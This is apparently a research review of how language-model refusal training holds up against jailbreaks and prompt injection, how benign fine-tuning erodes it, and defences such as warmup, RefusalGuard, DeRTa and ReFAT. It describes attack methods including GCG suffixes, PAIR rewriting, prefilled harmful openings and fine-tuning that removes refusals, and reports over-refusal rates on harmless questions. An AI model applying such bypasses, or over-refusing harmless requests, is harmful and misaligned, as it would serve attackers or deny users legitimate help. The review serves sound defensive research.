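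| Model | Attack success, original | After A3 | After ReSI | XSTest answered, before and after ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 64.2% | 17.0% | 96.0%, 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 95.6% | 27.7% | 96.0%, 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 57.2% | 37.7% | 96.4%, 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 88.4%, 85.6% |

Success against familiar attacks can be a misleading guide to how a model handles unfamiliar ones. A3 reduced Ministral's failures on single-message attacks from 85.2% to 20.4%, but hardly helped against the unfamiliar multi-message attack. ReSI did far better with little over-refusal, although Ministral lost about 5 points on a graduate-level science test. The multi-message attack still succeeded between 17% and 43% of the time.

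The repetition may not account for all of the improvement, because ReSI also searches for the best training method and data mixture, can add reinforcement learning, and adds matched harmless requests when a model starts to refuse too much. On Qwen, an existing method that trains an attacker and a defender together did as well as ReSI against the multi-message attack. The loop accepted between one and three updates per model and stopped when no further update improved safety while keeping over-refusal and instruction-following within set limits. The attackers may therefore still have had successful prompts when it stopped.

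*GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI has used progressively stronger automated attackers in training each main model since GPT-5.2. When OpenAI ran its latest attacker afresh against each model from GPT-5.3 onward, the success rate fell with every release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also trained on the weaker half of the attacks and tested on the stronger half, and it held back whole kinds of task, such as coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.

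These results concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The right response is to ignore those instructions and finish the user's task, so a model that refused everything would not score well. OpenAI says its attacker has had less training on jailbreaks that seek harmful answers. The models also differ in more than their safety training, so it is hard to know how much the repeated attacks contributed.

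Still, the falling success rate contrasts with the purple experiment, which also had a fairly clear rule and an attacker that searched again after the model changed. OpenAI's models became much harder to break, perhaps because they trained on far more attacks than 10 suffixes. OpenAI's attacker also had a harder job, since it could query the model only a limited number of times and could not inspect the weights.

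## How later fine-tuning weakens the refusal

A model that resists new attacks can lose much of that protection after *benign fine-tuning*, which is further training on ordinary tasks, such as summarising chats or solving maths problems, using data that contains no harmful content. The person training the model usually wants it to keep refusing attacks and may not notice when it stops.

Fine-tuning intended to remove the refusal can work quickly. In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six update steps. Accidental damage is easier to deal with because the person training the model can choose settings that limit it and test the result.

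### How much ordinary training weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi and co-authors, 2023) was the first to demonstrate that later fine-tuning can weaken refusal. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026), the 2023 paper showed that training on the general instructions in Alpaca made models refuse less, and that benign data was enough to break the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model.

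The damage varies widely between tasks and models. In the later study by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests in HEx-PHI before any further training. That rose to 23.4% after training on chat summaries, 15.4% after training on database queries, and only 3.3% after training on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9% on the same three tasks. Gemma may not be more resistant, though, because the researchers trained it with a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

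Training on maths weakened refusal much more in another study, *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), which trained two models on GSM8K with LoRA. Like QLoRA, LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to between 34% and 39% of the prompts in three test sets, and Gemma-2-2B to between 39% and 46%. The only starting rate in the paper is 7%, from a separate Llama run, so the size of Gemma's increase is unknown. Training Llama on medical exam questions or general instructions instead of maths led to nearly the same rates (33% to 40%).

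The training method can matter more than the task. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared LoRA with training that updates all the weights. They started from the chat versions of two models and also gave each extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that got a harmful answer before and after training on Alpaca.

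| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
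| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The results for training all the weights are alarming, but they probably overstate the risk to a careful user. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most people would discard a model this badly damaged, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. With LoRA, the MMLU score stayed at 65% or above, so the LoRA columns are a better guide to a training run that someone would use.

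The two models trained on 256 extra safety examples are the closest to a model given a small fix for discovered prompts. Neither gave any harmful answers on this test before the Alpaca training. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, both gave more harmful answers than the models without the extra safety training. These are averages over only two runs, and the reason for the difference isn't clear, but a perfect score right after a fix is evidently a poor guide to how long the fix will last.

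The weakness also appears in models that learned to refuse through preference training rather than from example refusals, and in models that take speech as input. A version of Llama trained to refuse with one preference method, DPO, went from 0% to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Roh and colleagues trained each of three speech models on random portions of a set of harmless spoken questions, then tested it on spoken versions of AdvBench's harmful requests.

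| Model | Before | A quarter of the data | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Kimi-Audio's sudden jump suggests that a single training run can be misleading. The choice of training questions also matters. When Kimi-Audio was trained on the quarter of the data whose questions were closest in meaning to harmful prompts, its rate reached 87.1%. Those questions were harmless, so a filter for harmful content would have let them through.

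These rates are not comparable across studies because the studies judge harmfulness differently. Qi and colleagues, for example, count a reply as harmful only if GPT-4 gives it the highest of five harm scores, while Roh and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier.

### Large early changes to the first words

Qi and colleagues suspect that the damage starts with the way chat models open their helpful replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat has learned to begin with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in a task data set often start without such a phrase. The model gives the first tokens of these answers a low probability, so the loss on them is high and the first updates change its openings a great deal. Safety training also mostly changes the first words of a reply, so these updates can disrupt refusals too.

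If this is right, most of the damage should happen early, and smaller first steps should prevent much of it. Both predictions held. During fine-tuning on chat summaries, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, then to 25.5% by the end of the run, more than 600 steps in. For database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (*warmup*), the final rate for chat summaries was 3.8% instead of 23.4%.

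The warmup result is good evidence that the early training steps matter. It is weaker evidence about where in the reply the damage occurs, because warmup would also help if large early updates damaged something other than the first words.

Some other findings fit this explanation less well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 general instructions from the Dolly data set. They scored the safety of its replies with a reward model, which is trained to rate text. The score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early phase, when the relevant weights were changing fastest. Most of the drop, to below 1, came after those changes had slowed.

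Roh and colleagues also trained two of their models on the same questions and answers, once as speech and once as text. With a quarter of the data, Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 20.2% after training on speech but fell to 2.1% after training on text. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after text (16.4%) than after speech (9.4%). An explanation based only on the first words of the replies would have predicted similar damage from both forms, since the replies were the same. All the harmful test requests were spoken, which complicates the comparison, but the form of the training prompts clearly matters as well as the replies.

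### Recognising harm but no longer refusing

A second explanation is that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but recognising them no longer leads it to refuse. If so, the model's internal state should still indicate that a request is harmful, and a small intervention should restore the refusals.

Guo and colleagues looked for such signs by converting Llama's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. Before the Alpaca training, the scores for refusal words overtook those for compliant words in the late layers. After it, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and went higher. The tendency to refuse therefore remained, but was too weak to produce a refusal. This doesn't directly show that the model still recognised harm, since it could favour refusal words for other reasons.

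Guo and colleagues then copied the internal state of the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. But after the final layer, the model only converts its state into token scores, so copying that state will restore nearly the whole difference wherever the change began.

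Guo and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in each block of weights. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They interpret this as a sign that training disrupted the route from recognition to refusal. However, the measure uses squared gradients, which grow when a refusal becomes less likely. If a refusal token's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.97, the gradient on its score triples and the squared gradient rises ninefold. The increase could therefore be a result of weaker refusals, although that wouldn't explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers.

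The ease of repair is stronger evidence that some of the safety training survived. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. But this needs to be compared with the number of examples a base model with no earlier safety training needs to reach 0%. If it also needs only ten, the quick recovery is weak evidence that anything survived.

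Guo and colleagues also made the damaged models begin their replies with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". Harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained with 10,000. They argue that the safety knowledge must have survived the later training, because the prefix adds none. But similar openings also made base models much safer in Qi and colleagues' tests. The difference between 34.9% and 2.1% is more informative, because it suggests that some effect of the larger amount of safety training survived.

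In the speech models, Roh and colleagues found that the internal refusal signal in the late layers shrank after fine-tuning. They conclude that the models still detected harm, partly because the component that processes sound stayed frozen. But that component represents the speech, and a model can process a request accurately without recognizing it as harmful. The measure of the refusal signal for Qwen2.5-Omni is also unreliable, because the researchers defined it by comparing 519 refused requests with the only one the model answered.

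Roh and colleagues believe that text models are different and lose both recognition and refusal, which contradicts Guo and colleagues. Researchers could settle this directly by training a probe for harmful requests on the model's internal states, as Zhang and colleagues did for replies already under way, and applying it before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The second explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments measures recognition well enough to confirm it.

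### A return to the pretrained model

The third explanation is that fine-tuning lets a model slip back toward its state before safety training. Ji and colleagues call this tendency *elasticity*. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, the model regresses quickly because pretraining data dominates what it has learned.

This predicts that almost any further training will weaken refusals, and that the model will behave more like its pretrained version. The first prediction is fairly well supported, since training on maths, medicine, chat summaries and general instructions each weakened refusals in at least one model. Gemma is an exception, because its results stayed nearly unchanged in Qi and colleagues' study, but its low learning rate may explain this.

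The second prediction has mixed support. On StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts, Llama was safe 44.8% of the time as released, 90.5% after training on 10,000 safety examples, and 47.0% after a further 100 Alpaca examples. The model seems to have returned almost exactly to where it was before the extra safety training. On HEx-PHI, however, its rate of harmful answers rose far above where it started, from 6.2% as released to 59.6%. A return all the way to its pretrained state could explain this, but the model should then have kept the knowledge it gained in pretraining. Llama's MMLU score collapsed when Guo and colleagues trained all its weights on 5,000 examples, so general damage must explain at least part of the result there.

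Wang and colleagues made one copy of Qwen3-8B safer and another deliberately unsafe, and recorded how each copy's weights differed from the original's. During ordinary training, the model's weights moved steadily toward those of the unsafe copy but hardly moved away from those of the safer copy. This suggests that ordinary training does not simply reverse safety training.

That counts somewhat against a simple reversal, but the safer copy shows the effect of *additional* safety training, which may change different weights than the original round did. Movement toward the unsafe copy is also hard to interpret. That copy's training and Dolly both teach a model to answer requests, so the two might share a direction that has little to do with danger. Comparing the drift with a third copy, trained on another harmless data set, would help rule this out.

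The three explanations are compatible, since large early updates could break the link between recognition and refusal and so let the model slip toward its earlier behaviour. The explanation based on early updates has the best support, because warmup changed only the size of the first steps and prevented most of the damage in two of Qi and colleagues' three tasks. The third task, maths, did little damage even without warmup.

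### Whether canned refusals are easier to undo

No study isolates the effect of the canned wording on how well refusals survive later training. *Refuse without Refusal* varied the wording but did not then fine-tune the models on other tasks. In their main comparison, Guo and colleagues varied the amount of extra safety data but did not test one fixed refusal sentence against many.

Later fine-tuning could weaken a canned refusal either more or less than it weakens varied ones. Labunets found that refusals with more varied openings were harder to remove by editing a small model's internal state. If a canned refusal depends on fewer internal directions, ordinary training might also disturb it more easily. But that attack removes a direction chosen for its link to refusal, while training on maths doesn't target that direction and might leave it unchanged.

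A canned refusal could be more resistant to later fine-tuning at first. Training on one sentence can push the probability of its first token close to 1, so later updates have to change the model's scores a lot before another token becomes more likely. Kim and Kim found that models trained with stock statements made much more certain first-token predictions on harmful requests. That certainty could delay the weakening of the refusal without preventing it.

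The utility data may matter more than either effect. If Qi and colleagues are right that stock openings on helpful replies cause the largest early updates, a developer might protect refusals by using helpful examples with varied openings, including some that begin with the answer.

To test the effect of the wording, a researcher could train copies of one chat model on the same discovered prompts and utility data, some with a single refusal sentence and some with refusal sentences that start with different words. The researcher would then train all the copies on the same ordinary task, with several random seeds each. The copies should refuse equally often before this second training, because otherwise a difference in refusal rates afterward might only reflect an earlier one.

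### Protecting the opening tokens

Qi and colleagues' defence is a modified loss that limits how far the first few tokens can move from the original model's predictions. For an ordinary task example with prompt x and reply y, the loss is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log [ p_new(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_original(y_t | x, y_<t) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β_t sets the strength of the limit at position t. The effect is easier to see in the gradient. If r is the token's new probability divided by its original one, the modified loss multiplies the usual gradient by

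w_t = 2 / (1 + r^(β_t))

If training has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the original model, the researchers' settings shrink the gradient to 48% of its usual size for the first token (β = 0.5), about 2% for the second to fifth (β = 2), and 89% for all later tokens (β = 0.1). The model can therefore keep learning the body of the answer after its opening has almost stopped changing. The method needs no harmful prompts, but it requires the original model's probabilities.

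At the first step, r and the multiplier are both 1, whatever the value of β. The limit has no effect until training has changed the model, so the researchers combined it with warmup. They also tested the limit and warmup separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell below gives the rate of harmful answers, then the task score.

| Training | Chat summaries | Database queries | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
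| Ordinary | 23.4%, 51.7 | 15.4%, 99.1 | 3.3%, 41.7 |
| Warmup only | 3.8%, 51.9 | 3.3%, 99.1 | 2.9%, 41.6 |
| Modified loss only | 23.1%, 50.2 | 2.0%, 98.6 | 3.1%, 37.2 |
| Both | 3.2%, 50.1 | 3.2%, 98.5 | 2.0%, 37.4 |

For these ordinary tasks, warmup alone provides nearly all the benefit with no visible downside. The modified loss fails on chat summaries without warmup, and it lowers the maths score by about four points. That drop is roughly a quarter of the model's gain from maths training, which began at a score of 25.5. Qi and colleagues credit the modified loss with most of the safety improvement, but that conclusion depends on their tests of deliberate attacks.

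Applying a strong limit to every token is worse. With β at 2 throughout, maths accuracy fell to 2.1%, far below where it started.

Training a model before release to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer may also help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included examples of such refusals. When they later trained this version on chat summaries without warmup, it gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same training. They did not test a model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement might come from the extra safety data rather than from where the refusals appeared.

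### RefusalGuard and LoRA

RefusalGuard works on the model's internal state instead of its output. Before the task training, Asif and Amiri find a few internal directions that they associate with refusing. They then freeze the model's weights and learn small edits to its internal state that improve its performance on the task. The loss is

L = L_task + λ · Σ ‖P(h_new − h_old)‖²

where h_old and h_new are the internal states before and after an edit, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. A larger λ makes changes along those directions more costly but leaves the others free for the task.

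| Model and task | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, maths | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

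RefusalGuard also replaces LoRA with another way of adapting the model, so the table alone can't show that protecting the refusal directions made the difference. A separate comparison on Llama changed only λ. The rate of harmful answers was 41% with λ at 0, 12% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.5, while the usefulness score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces harmful answers, with a modest loss of usefulness.

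Asif and Amiri did not test RefusalGuard on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Because the method preserves the original refusal directions, it might also preserve any over-refusal that came with them. If the original model learned to refuse short commands, a model adapted with RefusalGuard could still refuse them.

LoRA alone does not reliably protect refusals. It prevented most of the early damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but fine-tuning on 5,000 examples still raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 44.8%, and Asif and Amiri's LoRA runs also did serious damage. LoRA might preserve refusals partly by changing the model less overall. Guo and colleagues measured general ability but not how well each method learned from Alpaca, so it is hard to tell how much, if at all, LoRA reduced that learning. They also tested an optimiser designed to find weights that tolerate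 small changes, but it was less effective than LoRA in every comparison.

### Choosing and adding data

A user can also leave out risky training examples. In Roh and colleagues' study, training Audio Flamingo 3 on the questions farthest from harmful prompts made it safer than it was originally, whether the researchers measured distance by meaning or by sound. The method failed on Qwen2.5-Omni, where training on the questions farthest in meaning raised harmful answers on a second test set, SafetyBench, from 3.4% to between 17% and 20%. Filtering also discards data that the user presumably wanted the model to learn from.

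Guo and colleagues tried something similar with text, using two existing selection methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. After fine-tuning on these examples, Llama gave harmful answers 52.7% or 66.7% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 76.2% for random examples. The selection helped, but both rates were still far above the 6.2% measured before fine-tuning.

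Wang and colleagues propose scoring each training example's risk by how much more its gradient pushes the weights toward an unsafe copy of the model than toward a safer one. They report that the score works across several models and training methods. However, the user has to make and store the unsafe copy, which is a drawback for someone who only wants to train a better maths tutor.

Mixing safety examples into the task data is simpler, but there is little direct evidence that it preserves existing refusals. In the closest result, Bianchi and colleagues made base models much safer by fine-tuning them on data that contained 2% to 5% safety examples. Those models had no earlier safety training, so a chat model that already has it might need a smaller share.

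Guo and colleagues found that very few examples are enough to repair the model afterwards, but the repair can lower its scores on other tasks. After all weights were trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the repair lowered scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by 10.6 points for one version of Llama and 13.0 points for one version of Qwen. With LoRA, the same scores hardly changed. The published tests don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, and a model just trained only on refusals could reach 0% harmful answers by refusing far too much.

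A system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests requires no training. It cut harmful answers on AdvBench to nearly zero in the speech models that Roh and colleagues had damaged most. Again, they did not report how often the models refused harmless requests. Such refusals rose sharply when Röttger and colleagues gave Llama 2 a safety prompt.

For someone fine-tuning a model today, warmup and a modest learning rate are sensible first steps because they take almost no extra effort. LoRA is worth trying if it learns the task well enough. RefusalGuard's results are promising but come from one group. A repair can wait until a test shows that the model needs one.

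### Testing before and after

The test should run the same prompts through the model before and after the task training, with the chat template, system prompt and sampling settings that real users will get. It needs at least four kinds of prompt:

- Plain harmful requests
- Attack prompts, including the discovered prompts from the original fix and some new ones
- Benign neighbours, and harmless requests written in the style of the attacks
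- Ordinary requests from the new task

Harmful answers and refusals should be counted separately, since a reply can be neither. A damaged model may respond to a bomb-making request with nonsense, which isn't counted as a harmful answer but doesn't show that the model still refuses. Testing several checkpoints also helps, because the damage appeared within ten steps in one study and much later in another.

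Testing the same prompts before and after fine-tuning makes small changes easier to judge. Suppose that 12 harmful requests change from a safe reply to a harmful one, and 3 change the other way. If fine-tuning had no real effect and each change was equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time. If tokens are sampled at random, each prompt should get several replies so that chance in a single reply doesn't decide the result.

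The harmless prompts matter most after a repair. Here is an invented example:

| | Original model | After task training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 70% | 99% |
| Benign neighbours refused | 10% | 5% | 45% |
| Difference (points) | 85 | 65 | 54 |

The repaired model does best of the three on harmful requests, but it is the worst at telling them apart from harmless ones. It refuses nearly half of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The user should return to the version before the repair and retrain it with fewer refusal examples, or with matched harmless examples mixed in.

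## Training targets other than a canned refusal

Replacing the canned refusal with another training target can help test whether it caused a problem. If the problem disappears while the refusal text stays much the same, the text was probably not the cause. Some of the methods below keep a short stock refusal and change only when the model has to produce it. Others train the model to reason first or to give a partial answer, which goes further than the explanation-only replies that Kim and Kim tested.

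### Returning to a refusal after a bad start

Ordinary refusal training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its first token. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if nothing else changes. But an attacker who can supply the first token still gets the rest of the answer.

*Recovery examples* train the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to 256 requests, cut each one off after a random number of tokens (up to 100), often in mid-sentence, and added a refusal there. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part. Half of the time, they left out the harmful text and trained on an ordinary refusal. These examples had a weight of 0.2 in the loss, and the other 0.8 went to ordinary instructions answered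 by the original model.

This training raised the KL divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, so the change did go deeper. It also made Llama-2-7B-Chat harder to attack:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
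| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst reply across many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became very good at resisting attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer, which is almost exactly the situation in its training data. GCG still succeeded almost one time in five. The model became slightly less helpful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

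As with chat summaries, most of the protection survived later fine-tuning on database queries. The model then gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the original model. But fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised that rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

Qi and colleagues did not report testing for over-refusal, but when Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 in a similar way, it still learned refusal triggers.

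*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, found that attackers who control how the software picks tokens can still get harmful text from models given recovery training. The paper proposes PRESTO, which adds a training term that limits how much attention the model gives to harmful tokens already in the reply. Under the new attack, PRESTO improved the average score on a harmfulness test by a factor of up to 4.7.

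### Refusing at every position

A recovery example has only one point at which the model switches to a refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) introduced Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), which combines recovery examples with practice at every position in the harmful answer. For a harmful request q and a harmful answer a, the extra loss is

−Σ_t log p("sorry" | q, a_<t)

where a_<t is the part of the answer before token t. A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives the model 200 places to practise refusing. The target at each place is the single word "sorry", so the extra loss uses an even more uniform target than a canned refusal. If fixed wording were what made refusals shallow, this should work badly.

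The method worked well in a study that trained the Llama-3-70B base model on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions and tested each part of the method separately. The averages for the two middle rows are calculated from the results for the six attacks.

| Training | Hidden in a coding task | Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | Chat template removed | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
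| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| Recovery examples | 88.0% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 36.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Both (DeRTa) | 21.5% | 24.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

This table includes the comparison with ordinary refusals that Qi and colleagues' experiment lacked. Recovery examples helped greatly when the attacker removed the chat template, but not when a second model rewrote the request or when the harmful request emerged only as the model completed some code. Practice at every position helped against all three attacks. DPO training with the same safe and harmful replies didn't help against the coding attack, so showing the model harmful answers was not enough by itself.

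DeRTa left the average score on maths, knowledge and general instructions almost unchanged (81.9 with ordinary refusals, 81.4 with DeRTa), but refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. One possible reason is that the first words of a harmful answer are often harmless, such as "Here are the steps". The model has to rely on the prompt to predict "sorry" after them, and DeRTa gives it many more chances to strengthen the prompt features it uses.

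Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data cut the over-refusal rate to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The drop in over-refusal is large for so few examples, but they came from XSTest, and the researchers tested on its remaining questions. If all 200 were harmless questions, only 50 harmless ones were left, and 18.0% would be nine refusals. The model may also have learned the style of XSTest's questions, so a different test set would better show how far the improvement extends.

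DeRTa is good evidence that a fixed refusal doesn't have to be shallow. It also shows that deepening refusals and reducing over-refusal are separate goals, because the borderline examples removed most of the over-refusal without changing the word "sorry".

### Refusing without the usual internal signal

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, changed the model's internal state during training instead of the reply. For each layer, they calculated the *refusal feature*:

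r = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

They found that four quite different attacks shifted the internal state in roughly the opposite direction, making harmful requests look more like harmless ones. Resetting this part of the state to its usual value for harmful requests made the attacks succeed much less often, which suggests that the shift is part of how they work.

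Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal feature from the model's state on some of the harmful training requests and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to rely on other signs of harm. Because the weights change during training, the researchers recalculate the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This takes much less computation than searching for attacks. By their count, a training step takes 1.5 forward passes on average, compared with 11 for CAT and 2,566 for R2D2.

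Yu and colleagues also trained models on the same refusals without removing the feature, so the comparison isolates the internal change.

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | XSTest answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 97.2% | 7.24 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 96.4% | 6.85 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 97.6% | 6.98 |
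| **Mistral-7B**, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 92.4% | 7.02 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 88.4% | 6.70 |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 88.4% | 6.94 |
| **Gemma-7B**, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 89.2% | 6.60 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 88.4% | 6.46 |
| ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.75% | 88.7% | 6.53 |

Ordinary refusal training barely reduced GCG's success, while ReFAT, using the same refusals, cut it by half or more. The refusal text alone therefore does not explain why ordinary training gave weak protection. ReFAT also caused no more over-refusal than ordinary training.

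The low over-refusal is probably partly due to the training data. Half of the roughly 10,000 main training examples were harmless, and the researchers added 150 of XSTest's harmless questions, then tested on 100 others. They also scored over-refusal in an unusual way, by averaging the results of three classifiers designed to rate the safety of a reply. Those classifiers may not be the best way to measure whether a harmless question got a useful answer.

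The attacks that still worked often pushed the model into Italian or into slang. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the refusal feature from more varied requests. If they are right, ReFAT has a similar problem to training on discovered prompts, because its protection depends on which examples the developer chose.

### Training from easy examples to hard ones

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used DPO, so the model learned from pairs of safe and unsafe replies instead of copying one refusal. The study's method, Staged-Competence, orders these pairs by difficulty. It lets the untrained model answer each prompt and calculates

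m = cos(model's answer, safe reply) − cos(model's answer, unsafe reply)

using numerical summaries of the three texts. A high m means that the model already answers much like the safe reply, so the pair is easy. Training then goes through three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, the method starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. A quarter of the way through a stage, it draws on the easier half of that stage's pairs.

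Compared with ordinary DPO on the same data, the average success rate across five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. When the attacker supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama-3-8B. MMLU scores dropped by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

Staged-Competence strengthened the suppression of unsafe tokens throughout the reply, including between positions 20 and 100, as described earlier. Suppression became 2.7 times as strong at those positions and about three times as strong in total, so the later tokens' share of the change didn't grow. This may be because DPO limits how far a model moves from a reference model, and Staged-Competence resets the reference after each stage.

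The trained models rarely over-refused, refusing at most 1.1% of XSTest's harmless questions on average. Ordinary DPO produced similar rates. The starting models don't seem enough to explain the low rates. The researchers started from models that other developers had altered to remove their refusals, but Xue and colleagues also started from models of that kind, trained them to copy refusals, and got severe over-refusal. This suggests that learning from pairs of replies may do less damage than copying refusals, although the two studies also used different data and tests.

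### Rewarding the model for stopping

In Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, the model has no refusal text to copy. The researchers first trained a small probe to recognise the intent of a request from the model's internal state, whatever words had come since. They then gave the model harmful requests with part of a harmful answer or an attack suffix attached, sampled several continuations and rewarded the better ones. For each continuation, the penalty is

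Σ_t max(0, cos(g_t, z) − τ)

where z is the probe's reading of the original harmful request, g_t is its reading at token t, and τ is a threshold of 0.2. Suppose the similarity stays at 0.7 for as long as the answer is harmful. A model that continues for 100 tokens gets a penalty of 50, while one that stops after 10 gets a penalty of 5. A separate reward for general quality discourages empty or garbled replies.

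The method rewards any continuation that moves away from the harmful request, so the model can refuse in its own words. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate fell from 47.8% to 18.6% for GCG and from 27.1% to zero for attacks that supplied a compliant opening. Scores on maths, coding and truthfulness changed by less than four points in all four models tested. Zhou and colleagues reported no tests on harmless requests that look dangerous.

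They also did not report a token-by-token measure of the trained model's depth. Their evidence about depth comes from the original Llama 2, where a probe trained at the end of the request was right more than 98% of the time at that position but near chance after the reply began with "Sure, here is". They conclude that the model stops detecting the harm. However, Zhang and colleagues' probes still worked late in a reply when trained and used at an inserted assistant header. The information about harm may therefore change form during the reply, in which case a probe trained only at the end of the request would miss it.

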